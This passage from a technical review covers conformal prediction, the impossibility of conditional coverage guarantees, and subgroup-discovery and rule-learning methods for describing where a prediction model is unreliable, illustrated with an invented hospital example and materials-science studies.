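The clearest results on this problem concern prediction sets. The standard conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if higher accuracy among older patients makes up for it.

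Vladimir Vovk reported a milder case in a spam filter in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). He built prediction sets with a target error rate of 5% and averaged the results over eight random splits of the data. The sets missed the true label for 5.75% of all messages, but the rate was 9.06% for spam and 3.64% for legitimate email. Calibrating separately for each label brought these rates to 5.15% and 5.10%.

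The ideal would be conditional coverage, which requires the guarantee to hold at each input:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data and almost every x

Here C(X) is the prediction set, and "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Vovk, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, the authors of *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that any method with this property is useless when no single input has positive probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the result in this form:

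P(y in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, for every input x and every possible outcome y

With ten possible diagnoses and α = 0.05, the set would contain at least 9.5 of them on average, even when the right one was obvious. For a numerical outcome, the expected length of the interval would be infinite.

The proof compares two worlds that the data cannot tell apart. In simplified form, with numbers:

1. Suppose a method promises 95% coverage, but for every input in some set E it includes the label y with a probability of only 0.90. This probability is over the random draw of the data.
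2. Shrink E until the data will almost certainly miss it. If E has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 examples all miss it with a probability of 99%.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical outside E, but where every input in E has the outcome y.
4. The data can differ between the worlds only if an example falls in E. In the second world, the method therefore includes y with a probability of at most 0.91.
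5. In that world y is always the right answer inside E, so coverage there is at most 91%, which breaks the promise.

Any value below 0.95 leads to the same contradiction once E is small enough. The argument fails for an input with positive probability, because that probability limits how small E can be. With enough data, a method can judge such an input using only the records of that input.

One method satisfies the conditional coverage guarantee by ignoring the data and returning every possible outcome with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that no valid method produces smaller sets on average than this one at an input that has probability zero. This result applies to finite data without assumptions. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes that methods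 can still approach conditional coverage as the data grow, under regularity conditions.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose a method certifies that the model's error rate at x is below 20%. If the model were instead wrong on every input in a tiny set around x, the method would still issue the certificate almost as often. The error rate at x is a conditional mean (the mean loss given that input), and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians.

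### Guarantees for every large group

A doctor might accept poor predictions for a few rare patients, as long as no large group received them. Barber and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement to coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population.

A crude way to keep the miss rate at or below α in every group of share at least δ is to keep the overall miss rate at or below αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals, which can be far wider than 95% ones. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can produce shorter intervals on average, except by mixing in random empty sets.

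The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every group. If any set of inputs counts as a group, an analyst can define a region as the validation patients whom the model got wrong. For any imperfect model, that region has an error rate of 100%, which has no bearing on future patients. The proof similarly groups exactly those inputs whose outcomes happened to be extreme, so the intervals must be wide enough to include those outcomes.

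### Restricting the regions

The natural response is to seek guarantees only for a limited class of regions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is, is the size of the largest set of points from which the class can pick out every subset. Age ranges have VC dimension 2. For patients aged 40 and 60, a range can contain both, either one alone, or neither. But for patients aged 40, 50 and 60, no range contains the youngest and oldest without the middle one. With d features, balls and half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary) both have VC dimension d + 1.

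Barber and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to such classes of regions. For a new input x, their method computes the threshold needed for each region in the class that contains x and enough calibration examples, then uses the largest threshold. The guarantee then holds for every region in the class with a share of at least δ, though the computation may be impractical for many classes.

They also asked when the resulting intervals are short enough to be useful. They found that, with n examples, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee offers nothing beyond the crude solution if the class can pick out every subset of almost every set of 2n + 2 points. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), their intervals are close to the best of their type. The gap between these two conditions is wide. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the first requires a VC dimension of at least 2,002, while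 the second requires one well below about 2. With a million examples, the threshold in the second condition rises to about 520, well above the VC dimension of half-spaces with 20 features, which is 21.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, take a different route. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to a condition on weighting functions f:

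E[f(X) · (1{Y in C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0, for every f

The term 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Requiring the condition only for constant f gives marginal coverage. Requiring it for functions that are 1 inside a chosen group and 0 outside gives coverage within that group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this restriction as one way to partly avoid the impossibility result.

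Their method replaces the single threshold q̂ of standard conformal prediction with one that depends on the input x. Each group has a coefficient, and the threshold for x is the sum of the coefficients of the groups that contain x. To fit the coefficients, the method penalises a calibration score above its threshold by 1 − α per unit and a score below it by α per unit. With α = 0.1, the penalty per unit is nine times larger above the threshold than below it, so in the best fit about 90% of scores lie below their thresholds. Because every group has its own coefficient, this also holds within each group. The method includes the new input in the fit too, trying each of its possible outcomes in turn.

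The groups may overlap, but someone must choose them beforehand. For a collection 𝒢 of |𝒢| groups and n calibration examples, coverage in each group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) · P(G))

The upper bound also requires the scores to have a continuous distribution. With ten groups, 1,000 calibration examples and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the last term is 0.20. At a target of 90%, the upper bound then exceeds 100%, so it does not rule out sets that are larger than necessary. With 10,000 examples the term falls to 0.02, and large sets in a group are better evidence of poor predictions for that group, because the method has calibrated the sets to the group rather than to the average patient.

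Multicalibration applies the same idea to stated probabilities. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Let p(x) be the stated probability and p*(x) the true one, and sort the stated probabilities into bins. For groups, the error measure in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) becomes

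largest value, over groups G and bins B, of |E[(p(X) − p*(X)) · 1{X in G and p(X) in B}]|

In the earlier example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, accuracy was 94% for the 50 patients under 60 and 66% for the 50 older ones. If these patients are the whole population and confidence is the probability of being right, the measure is 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 for each age group but zero for the two together. The usual algorithm finds a group and a bin with a large discrepancy, shifts the predictions there a little, and repeats until no large discrepancy remains. Here it would move the confidence towards 0.94 for the younger patients and 0.66 for the older ones.

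The data that multicalibration requires grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but much faster as the target error shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples when the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε, compared with ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Multicalibration can remove systematic overconfidence from every group in the collection, but it gives no guarantee for groups outside it.

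### Counting the possible descriptions

A description language is also a restricted class of regions, and its size determines how much evidence a description needs. Consider first a group that the analysts chose before looking at any outcomes. For k errors among n patients, let p̂ = k/n. The 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

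The model was wrong for 20 of 50 untested patients over 75 at the hospital, which gives an interval of about 28% to 54% for its error rate. The whole interval lies above the 20% limit, so the evidence for a gap is good.

Now suppose that the analysts instead found this group by searching all rules with two conditions, such as "age over 75 and blood pressure below 120". With 20 features, 10 cut points per feature and two directions ("above" or "below"), each feature offers 20 conditions. There are 190 pairs of features, so there are 190 × 20 × 20 = 76,000 rules. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for all K rules at once with a probability of at least 95%, if each covers n validation patients:

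margin = √(ln(2K/0.05) / 2n)

| Rules considered | Margin with 50 patients | Margin with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | ±0.19 | ±0.04 |
| 76,000 (two conditions) | ±0.39 | ±0.09 |
| 9,120,000 (three conditions) | ±0.44 | ±0.10 |

If the rule was found by the search, 20 errors among 50 patients are compatible with any true error rate between 1% and 79%. This range is conservative because it ignores how much the rules overlap, but the same result is still much weaker evidence after a search than it would be for a rule chosen in advance.

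With 1,000 patients per rule, the margin for 76,000 rules is only about twice the margin for one, because it depends on K only through its logarithm. This does not hold for arbitrary sets of patients, as the region made of the model's own mistakes showed. Keeping descriptions short therefore helps with verification as well as reading, because it leaves few enough candidates for the data to rule out luck.

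### The worst subgroup found

Picking the subgroup with the highest observed error favors groups that had many errors by chance, as well as groups where the model predicts poorly. If a model has an error rate of exactly 12% everywhere and is tested on 100 separate groups of 50 patients, each group will have six errors on average. A single group has about a 3% chance of 11 or more errors, but the chance that at least one group has that many is about 96%. An analyst who reports the worst group will therefore almost certainly report an error rate of 22% or more, above the limit of 20%, even though the group's error rate on new patients will be about 12%.

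The usual remedy is to search for subgroups in one part of the data and test them in another. The analysts fix the rules before they see the test outcomes, so only the rules they test count towards K. For five rules, the Hoeffding margin is ±0.23 with 50 patients and ±0.05 with 1,000. Splitting the data leaves fewer records for both the search and the test.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, build this separation into a search for subgroups where a classifier with two labels performs badly. One of their performance measures is the ROC AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In their experiments, they split each dataset at random into four equal parts, for training, searching, significance testing and evaluation. The procedure after training is as follows:

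1. Search for conjunctions of up to four conditions whose members have a much lower AUC than the whole dataset. The search favours large subgroups and subgroups with a balanced mix of labels. It also penalises a rule that scores little better than a shorter version of itself.
2. For each subgroup found, compute the shortfall in AUC among its members in the testing data.
3. Draw 1,000 random subsets of the testing data with the same size and mix of labels, and compute the shortfall for each.
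4. Take the share of random subsets with a shortfall at least as large as the subgroup's. This is the p-value.
5. Correct for the number of subgroups tested, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

Matching the size matters because a small group's AUC varies a lot by chance. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the reported subgroups, however the tests depend on one another. Subgroups found in the same search often share many members, so their tests are far from independent.

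On a dataset of 48,842 adults, a basic search without the preferences for size and balance returned five subgroups with an average of 27 members. Their AUC was on average 0.92 below the overall value, close to the worst possible, but none passed the significance test. The full procedure, with those preferences, found 100 subgroups, of which 77 passed. The top five averaged 6,492 members and an AUC shortfall of 0.06. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 records to search, the test discarded almost every subgroup.

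Siegl and colleagues also planted a performance gap by reversing the model's scores for 54 people who shared a short description, which cut the model's AUC for that group from 0.90 to 0.10. The full search ranked closely matching subgroups first, while the basic search missed them. But with two other performance measures, even the full search found no subgroup that overlapped much with the planted one.

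A significant result means that the model ranks a subgroup's members worse than it ranks random groups of the same size and mix. It doesn't show that the error rate exceeds a particular limit, and a shortfall of 0.06 may be too small to matter to a user. The p-values are also coarse because they are estimated from only 1,000 random subsets. If only one of 100 subgroups were a real finding, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001 to pass the correction. That can happen only if the model ranks every random subset better than the subgroup. The procedure then records a p-value of zero, although 1,000 draws cannot establish a probability that small.

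### Smoothness and regions without data

Assumptions about the data allow stronger conclusions. A common one is that similar inputs have similar error rates, so nearby records provide evidence about an input with no records of its own. *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) uses an assumption of this kind to look for part of a level set. Its method chooses a region from a restricted class, aiming to include as much of the population as possible while ensuring that, with high probability, every input in the region belongs to the level set.

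Even so, the chosen region improves slowly with more data when there are many features. The paper proves a lower bound on how far the chosen region must fall short of the best one in the worst case. Suppose that η changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and that two other constants, which describe how thinly the data are spread and how quickly η rises above τ, are both 1. The bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d + 3)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with two features, and about 8 million times as much with 20.

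In a region with no data, any limit on the error rate depends on an assumption about how quickly the error rate can change. Suppose the clinical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90 has an error rate of 5% at ages 10 and 80. A patient aged 45 is 35 years from both. If the error rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per year of age, it is at most 12% for this patient. If it can change by a whole point per year, it could be as high as 40%. Records from other ages can show that a proposed limit on the rate of change is too low, but they cannot confirm that it holds between 10 and 80.

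The stronger assumption of a parametric model restores the guarantee that is otherwise impossible. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval has exact coverage at every input, however remote. Its width is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage, the measure of distance from the training data that chemists use for applicability domains. With one feature, an intercept and 100 records, h is 0.01 at the mean of the data and 0.26 at five standard deviations from it, so the interval at the remote input is only about 12% wider. If the true relationship stops being linear beyond the data, the interval may be badly wrong, and the records would contain no evidence of this.

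The hospital has no patients under 18, so without assumptions its data are consistent with any error rate for children. The analysts can still state that the model had no training records for children, and anyone can check this. To claim that the model's predictions for children are unreliable, they also need a premise about how children differ from adults, which has to come from medical knowledge or new records.

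## Describing regions with logical formulas

Clinical trial researchers publish eligibility criteria, such as a minimum age and a recent diagnosis, so that policy makers can see which patients the results apply to. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) aimed to provide the same kind of criteria for studies without random assignment. A logical formula can also describe the inputs on which a model is reliable or unreliable.

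### Conjunctions, disjunctions and rule lists

Formulas are built from conditions on single features, such as "age 75 or over" or "no blood test". A conjunction joins conditions with "and" and covers the inputs that meet all of them. When the features are numbers, a conjunction describes a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Each path through a decision tree is a conjunction.

A disjunction of conjunctions joins several boxes with "or", as in "(age 75+ and no test) or (under 18)". With enough boxes it can approximate almost any region, but each added box makes the description longer.

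A rule list puts its rules in order, and only the first rule that fits an input applies. A list for the invented hospital could read:

1. If the patient is 75 or over and had no test, the error rate is 40%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 75 or over, it is 25%.
3. Otherwise, it is 6.4%.

The second rule applies only to tested patients, although the test is not one of its stated conditions. Leaving out such conditions makes rule lists shorter, but a reader must remember the first nine rules to know what the tenth covers.

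### Subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining technique that searches for short conjunctions whose members have unusual values of some target quantity. To find knowledge gaps, analysts use the model's error or its uncertainty score as the target. The procedure has four parts:

1. List the candidate conditions. A yes-or-no feature gives two, and a numerical feature gives two for each cut point.
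2. Choose a quality function, which assigns a number to every rule.
3. Score the single conditions, then extend them by adding one condition at a time, up to a maximum length.
4. Prune the search by skipping all extensions of a rule if none of them could beat the best rule found so far.

The most common quality function counts excess errors. Suppose n patients have an overall error rate ē, and a group G of n_G patients has an error rate ē_G. At the overall rate the group would have n_G × ē errors, but it actually has n_G × ē_G. Dividing the excess by n gives

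quality(G) = (n_G / n) × (ē_G − ē) = support × (average in the subgroup − overall average)

The hospital's model is wrong for 118 of 1,000 validation patients, so ē is 0.118. At that rate, it would make 29.5 errors among the 250 patients over 75. It makes 70, an excess of 40.5. Dividing the excess by the 1,000 patients gives a quality of 0.0405.

| Rule (invented figures) | Support | Error rate | Quality |
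|---|---|---|---|
| Age 75+ | 0.25 | 28% | 0.0405 |
| Age 75+ and test done | 0.20 | 25% | 0.0264 |
| No test | 0.20 | 19% | 0.0144 |
| Age 75+ and no test | 0.05 | 40% | 0.0141 |
| Ages 18–74 and no test | 0.15 | 12% | 0.0003 |
| Ages 18–74 and test done | 0.60 | 5% | −0.0408 |

Pruning works because each wrong prediction adds (1 − ē)/n to a group's quality, while each right one subtracts ē/n. At best, extending a rule would keep all its wrong predictions and drop all its right ones. "No test" covers 38 errors, so no extension of it can score above 38 × 0.882/1,000, or 0.0335. Once the search has found "age 75+", which scores 0.0405, it can skip every rule that contains "no test".

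This strategy is called branch-and-bound. Sutton and colleagues note that finding the best conjunction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But with few descriptive features, their search took much less time than training the models.

### One rule for two causes

The best rule, "age 75+", groups tested patients, whose outcomes are noisy, with untested patients, for whom the model relies on outdated records. Fresh records would help only the untested patients.

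The merger happens because a group's quality is a sum over its members, so a rule's score is the sum of its parts' scores (0.0264 + 0.0141 = 0.0405). If two groups both have above-average error, a rule that covers both always scores higher than a rule for either one. "No test" outranks "age 75+ and no test" because it also covers 150 patients whose error rate is slightly above average.

Analysts can reduce the reward for size by raising support to the power a, with a below 1. In the hospital example, the untested older patients rank first if a is less than about 0.34. No value of a ranks the tested older patients first, because "age 75+" has both higher support and a higher error rate than that group.

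In *Coherent Collections of Rules Describing Exceptional Materials*, Foppa and Scheffler (2024) avoid choosing a single trade-off. They point out that many subgroups usually have similar scores, and keep the Pareto front, the subgroups that no other subgroup beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other. For the hospital, the front is "age 75+ and no test", "age 75+" and the set of all patients. The first two rules together show that the errors are concentrated among the untested.

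Foppa and Scheffler looked for stiff materials rather than model errors. Among 504 crystals of one family, they found 109 subgroups on or very near the front. Many covered nearly the same crystals, so the researchers sorted them into four clusters by overlap. A front therefore gives more information than a single best subgroup, but someone still has to condense it.

### Listing every large subgroup

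Another way to avoid missing the untested patients is to examine all rules that cover enough data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which uses a decision tree or works through combinations of conditions to search for problematic subgroups, called slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) explain in *SliceLine* that Slice Finder leaves out any slice inside a broader slice already judged problematic. In the hospital example, if it reported "age 75+", it would leave out "age 75+ and no test".

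Sagadeeva and Boehm instead compute the exact list of the K highest-scoring slices. Numerical features must first be sorted into bins. Their score is

score(G) = w × (ē_G/ē − 1) − (1 − w) × (n/n_G − 1)

where w is the weight on error, and the method reports only slices with positive scores. It prunes by using the fact that a slice with three conditions can't contain more records, or more total error, than any of the two-condition slices it extends.

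The results depend heavily on w. With w = 0.5, the score equals n/(2n_G) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), which is never positive because the share can't exceed 1. The pseudocode for SliceLine lists 0.5 as the default, which would return no slices. In the hospital example, "age 75+" has a positive score only if w is above 0.69, and the untested older patients outrank it only if w is above 0.94.

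Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely, partly because they require a minimum slice size, by default the larger of 32 records and 1% of the data. That confidence seems misplaced, since among 100 groups of 50 patients, at least one is very likely to look bad by chance.

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, which measures the divergence of a subgroup, for example its error rate minus the overall rate. The method adapts algorithms that find frequent combinations of items in a database. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) uses the same technique and reports that it can score 100,000 subgroups above a chosen support in about a dozen seconds.

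DivExplorer also divides a subgroup's divergence among its conditions, using Shapley values from game theory. A condition's share is the average change in divergence when it joins the others, taken over all possible orders. In the hospital, the divergence is 0.282 for "age 75+ and no test", 0.162 for "age 75+" alone and 0.072 for "no test" alone. The share for age is therefore

½ × (0.162 + (0.282 − 0.072)) = 0.186

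and the share for the missing test is 0.096. Age accounts for about two thirds of the excess error. The figures describe the pattern of errors, however, and give no hint that the actual cause is a change in treatment.

### The best subgroup at each size

Users often know how large a subgroup must be to matter, for example because they need enough patients for a follow-up study. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, ask for the most unusual subgroup with at least a given support. They measure unusualness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an error rate p in the subgroup and q overall is

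D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

They assume that the input space consists of a finite number of regions, called atoms, and that the distribution of outcomes is the same throughout each atom. They then prove that for every support threshold, some optimal subgroup consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one other atom.

Roughly, this is because if a subgroup contained only parts of two atoms, we could exchange a little of one for an equal amount of the other. Since the divergence is convex, at least one direction of exchange does not lower it. We can continue in that direction until the subgroup contains all or none of one of the two atoms.

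In the hospital, the four groups with data can serve as atoms. At a minimum size of 5%, the best subgroup is the untested patients over 75. At 10%, it is those 50 patients plus any 50 of the 200 tested patients over 75, with an error rate of 32.5%. At 25%, it is everyone over 75, so the two causes merge again, only because the user asked for a large group. At 60%, it is the tested younger patients, because the divergence counts unusually low as well as unusually high error.

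The partial atom is awkward to describe. A condition such as "blood pressure below 120" might happen to select 50 of the tested patients, but any other condition selecting 50 would do equally well, so the condition doesn't indicate where the model errs. An optimal subgroup may also be a union of boxes, which a single conjunction cannot express.

To apply the theorem, Yang and colleagues estimate the atoms with a decision tree and then add or remove them one at a time, because finding the best combination is NP-hard. They compared their method with four others on 19 datasets at five thresholds, and it found the most divergent subgroup in 78 of the 95 cases. Part of this lead arose because they scored a competitor's subgroup zero if it was too small for the threshold, and did not retune the competitors for each threshold. The targets were quantities in the data, such as house prices, so the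 result has not yet been shown for a model's errors.

### Rules for where a model is reliable

Sutton and colleagues were early to apply subgroup discovery to model error in full. They searched for reliable regions, so their quality function, which they call impact, reverses the difference:

impact = support × (overall average error − average error in the subgroup)

They first tested it on artificial data with two features, x₁ and x₂. The outcome was x₁³ − x₁ plus random noise whose size grew exponentially with x₂. They fitted three models, each of which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. The models differed only in the kernel, the function that measures similarity.

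| Kernel | Reliable region found | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.3 | The model can fit only a flat surface, and the curve is nearly straight here |
| Gaussian | −3.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.1 | Similarity fades with distance, so the model needs nearby data and little noise |
| Polynomial | −3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1 | The model fits the curve for every x₁, but noise at high x₂ distorts it at very low x₂ |

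The Gaussian and polynomial models had similar average errors, and only the rules revealed that they fail in different places.

The main study used 3,000 oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. Each of the three models used a different numerical representation of a crystal. MBTR counts the elements and records the distances between atoms, SOAP describes the density of atoms around each atom, and the n-gram representation counts chains of bonded atoms. Errors above 24.9 meV per metal atom counted as large. This threshold is half the average energy difference between the most stable crystal structure and the next, so a larger error can make the wrong structure appear most stable.

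| Model | Support of reliable region | Average error, overall → inside (meV) | Large errors, overall → inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 44% | 14.2 → 7.6 | 12.8% → 1.7% |
| SOAP | 78% | 14.1 → 11.7 | 13.3% → 9.0% |
| n-gram | 52% | 14.7 → 10.2 | 16.2% → 10.8% |

The rule for the MBTR model was "at least 50 atoms in the repeating unit, an angle γ of at most 98.83° and an average aluminium–oxygen distance of at most 2.06 Å". Sutton and colleagues searched for rules among 500 test materials and measured the errors on another 100, repeating this for six splits of the data. They found the MBTR rule in four of the six splits. The 1.7% rate of large errors therefore represents only about three errors among some 175 materials, so the true rate is uncertain, although 1.7% is far below 12.8%.

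Two further checks support the method. A fourth model, which used only the chemical composition, had an average error of 65.5 meV overall and 60.2 meV inside its best region, so the search did not produce a good region where none should exist. The second check was on the SOAP model's rule, which required the longest side of the repeating unit to be at most 3.87 times the shortest. Sutton and colleagues suspected that this condition came from the representation's cut-off radius of 10 Å, beyond which it ignores other atoms. When they raised the radius to 30 Å, longer than any unit in the data, the condition disappeared from the rule.

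### The complement of a rule

A rule for the reliable region does not directly give a rule for the unreliable region, because the opposite of "A and B and C" is "not A or not B or not C". A crystal is outside the MBTR domain if it has fewer than 50 atoms in its repeating unit, or if its angle or aluminium–oxygen distance exceeds the rule's limit. These three conditions define overlapping regions, and the model may be unreliable in each for a different reason.

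The model may also be reliable in much of the region outside its domain. For the MBTR model, the reported figures imply that only about 22% of predictions there had large errors. A material can fall outside the domain simply because including it would have slightly raised the rule's average error.

In the hospital example, searching for low error and searching for high error lead to different unreliable regions. The best rule for low error is "ages 18–74 and test done", with an impact of 0.0408. Its complement, "age 75+ or no test", covers 400 patients with an error rate of 22%, but 150 of them are younger patients for whom the model is about as accurate as average. The search for high error returned "age 75+", which covers 250 patients with an error rate of 28%. For warning users, it is therefore better to search for the unreliable region directly than to negate a rule for the reliable one.

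### OverRule and regions without comparable data

Oberst and colleagues describe regions with disjunctions of conjunctions. Their problem comes from medical studies that compare treatments. If doctors always gave a certain kind of patient the same drug, the records can't show how such patients would have done on another. The treatments "overlap" only where patients had a real chance of receiving each of them. The algorithm, OverRule, works in three steps:

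1. Find a rule for the region where the study has enough patients.
2. Fit a model of the probability that a patient receives each treatment, and mark the patients for whom every such probability exceeds a limit.
3. Find a second rule that separates the marked patients from the others in the first region. The overlap is the region that satisfies both rules.

The first step also helps with the gaps in a prediction model's training data. OverRule scatters random points evenly over a box that contains all possible inputs. It then looks for a rule that covers at least a chosen share of the real records while minimising

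share of random points covered + λ₀ × (number of conjunctions) + λ₁ × (total number of conditions)

The two penalties keep the rule short. Suppose the hospital's random patients have ages from 0 to 100, half of them had the test, and the rule must cover 99% of the 9,540 training records. The rule "age 18+" covers all the records and 82% of the random patients. The rule "(age 18+ and test done) or (age 75+)" covers 99.6% of the records but only 53.5% of the random patients. With both penalties at 0.05, the shorter rule scores 0.82 + 0.10 = 0.92 and the longer one scores 0.535 + 0.25 = 0.785, so the longer one is chosen because its score is lower. With both penalties at 0.1, the scores rise to 1.02 and 1.035. The trivial rule that covers every input scores 1, so penalties this heavy favor a rule that doesn't describe the region at all.

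The complement of the longer rule, "under 75, and either under 18 or no test", covers exactly the two groups with too few training records. Negation works well here because the rule fits tightly around the data. With more conjunctions, the complement becomes harder to read, since rewriting it as a list of boxes can produce exponentially many boxes.

Oberst and colleagues report that small rules were often about as accurate as estimators with no readable form. A medical practitioner who tried the results found separate rules for "too few patients" and "no overlap" clearer. Separate rules also distinguish these two causes, which a single rule for high error does not.

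### Rules for large prediction sets

Du and colleagues search for subgroups using an uncertainty score, which is the size of the prediction set or, for numerical outcomes, the length of the interval. Their quality function subtracts the subgroup's average score from the overall average. It doesn't account for the number of records in the subgroup, so only a minimum record count keeps subgroups from becoming tiny. They allow two conditions per rule and apply the method to a neural network on seven datasets.

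Some of the rules are informative. One rule for intensive-care records covers patients with blood urea nitrogen above 87.7 and albumin of at most 2.6, whose prediction intervals were about 36% longer than average. A clinician could recognise this group and investigate why its intervals are longer.

The most extreme result came from data on how widely people shared online news articles. The average prediction set held 8.4 of the ten possible labels, but in the most uncertain subgroup it held all ten, which excluded no level of popularity. The rule for this subgroup requires a score above 0.927 on one automatically derived topic and an absolute title sentiment of at most 1. Since title sentiment runs from −1 to 1, the second condition excludes nothing. The next two rules repeat the topic condition and require title sentiment above 0.333 and above 0.222, with identical scores, so all three rules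 give the same finding about one topic. Siegl and colleagues penalize rules that barely improve on a shorter version, which would remove such duplicates.

Du and colleagues present their uncertainty measure as rigorous because conformal prediction guarantees coverage, but that guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the whole population and not necessarily within the subgroups they find.

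This matters for the subgroups that the method lists as the most certain, but hardly for the news articles, where a set with all ten labels always contains the right one. If the hospital's coverage target is 90% and each patient again has the group's average stated error, the conformal threshold is 0.75, so each set contains the outcomes with a probability of at least 0.25. Tested patients over 75 get sets of two outcomes. Untested patients over 75 get sets of one, like the group the model predicts best, but those sets contain the true outcome only 60% of the time. Overall coverage doesn't reveal this shortfall, because it is 95%, which is above the target.

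Analysts could correct this by leaving the rules unchanged after the search and then recalibrating on fresh records with the group-by-group method of Gibbs and colleagues.

### Rules that abstain

All these methods describe another model from outside. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, instead build a classifier, FERL, from rules that express ignorance themselves. Each rule fires with a strength φ between 0 and 1, depending on how well the input meets its conditions. If the rule gives label c the probability p(c), it assigns

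φ × p(c) to each label c, and 1 − φ to "unknown"

FERL combines the rules that fire into a value for each label and a value for "unknown". It then predicts every label whose value is at least the highest value minus the value for "unknown", and abstains if all labels qualify. Suppose one rule fires with strength 0.3 and gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The outcomes then have values of 0.27 and 0.03, and "unknown" has 0.70, so both outcomes qualify and FERL abstains. At a strength of 0.9, the outcomes have values of 0.81 and 0.09, and "unknown" has 0.10, so FERL predicts only the first outcome.

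The combination treats the rules as independent evidence, which they rarely are. If three copies of the weak rule fire together, the values become about 0.59, 0.05 and 0.36, and FERL now predicts the first outcome even though the copies add no new evidence. Rules from nearby parts of a large tree can be nearly identical, so the largest version of FERL combines only the rules at the ends of the tree's branches.

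A rule's strength also falls to zero when a feature lies outside its range in the rule's training data. In the hospital, no rule would fire for a ten-year-old, and FERL would abstain and report age as the reason. This protection depends on where the tree splits. In the clinical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90, if a rule covers both groups and doesn't use age, no range excludes a 40-year-old. FERL fits a normal distribution to each feature the rule doesn't use, but if the two groups were equally large, the age distribution would be centred at about 46 and the 40-year-old would look typical.

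On 30 tabular datasets, the version with about six rules reached an average accuracy of 77.8%, the version with about 143 rules reached 83.2%, and a random forest reached 86.6%. A person could read the six-rule version in full, but it was nearly nine percentage points less accurate than the random forest, which is not readable. When the researchers withheld one class from training, the rules still fired on inputs from that class, so ignorance alone did not identify them. The separate check on unused features identified more of them. At a setting that accepted 95% of inputs from known classes, the largest version rejected 36.5% of inputs from the withheld class, compared with 31.3% for a method based on distance to the training data.

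FERL's knowledge gap is the region where no rule fires strongly or the rules conflict. FERL does not state this region as a formula, so a reader has to work out the complement of up to 143 rules.

### Rules need meaningful features

A common objection is that short rules are useful only if their features mean something. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez concede that rules learned directly from image pixels are uninformative. A condition such as "pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3" is easy to check, but a reader can't tell from it what kind of image the model gets wrong.

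The solution is to describe regions with features other than the model's inputs, as Sutton and colleagues did for crystals. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) does this for images by running SliceLine on labels attached to each picture, so a slice can be "male and more than 90% hidden from view". When there are no labels, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to annotate the data by any criterion the user defines.

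The rules can be no better than the labels they use. In one test of FERL, a neural network estimated the probability that a bird in a photograph had each of many named attributes, and the rules used only those estimates. Recalibrating the estimates raised the rules' accuracy in classifying birds into 200 species from 59.4% to 65.2%. These rules predict species rather than describe unreliable regions, but a search for such regions would also depend on the quality of its labels.

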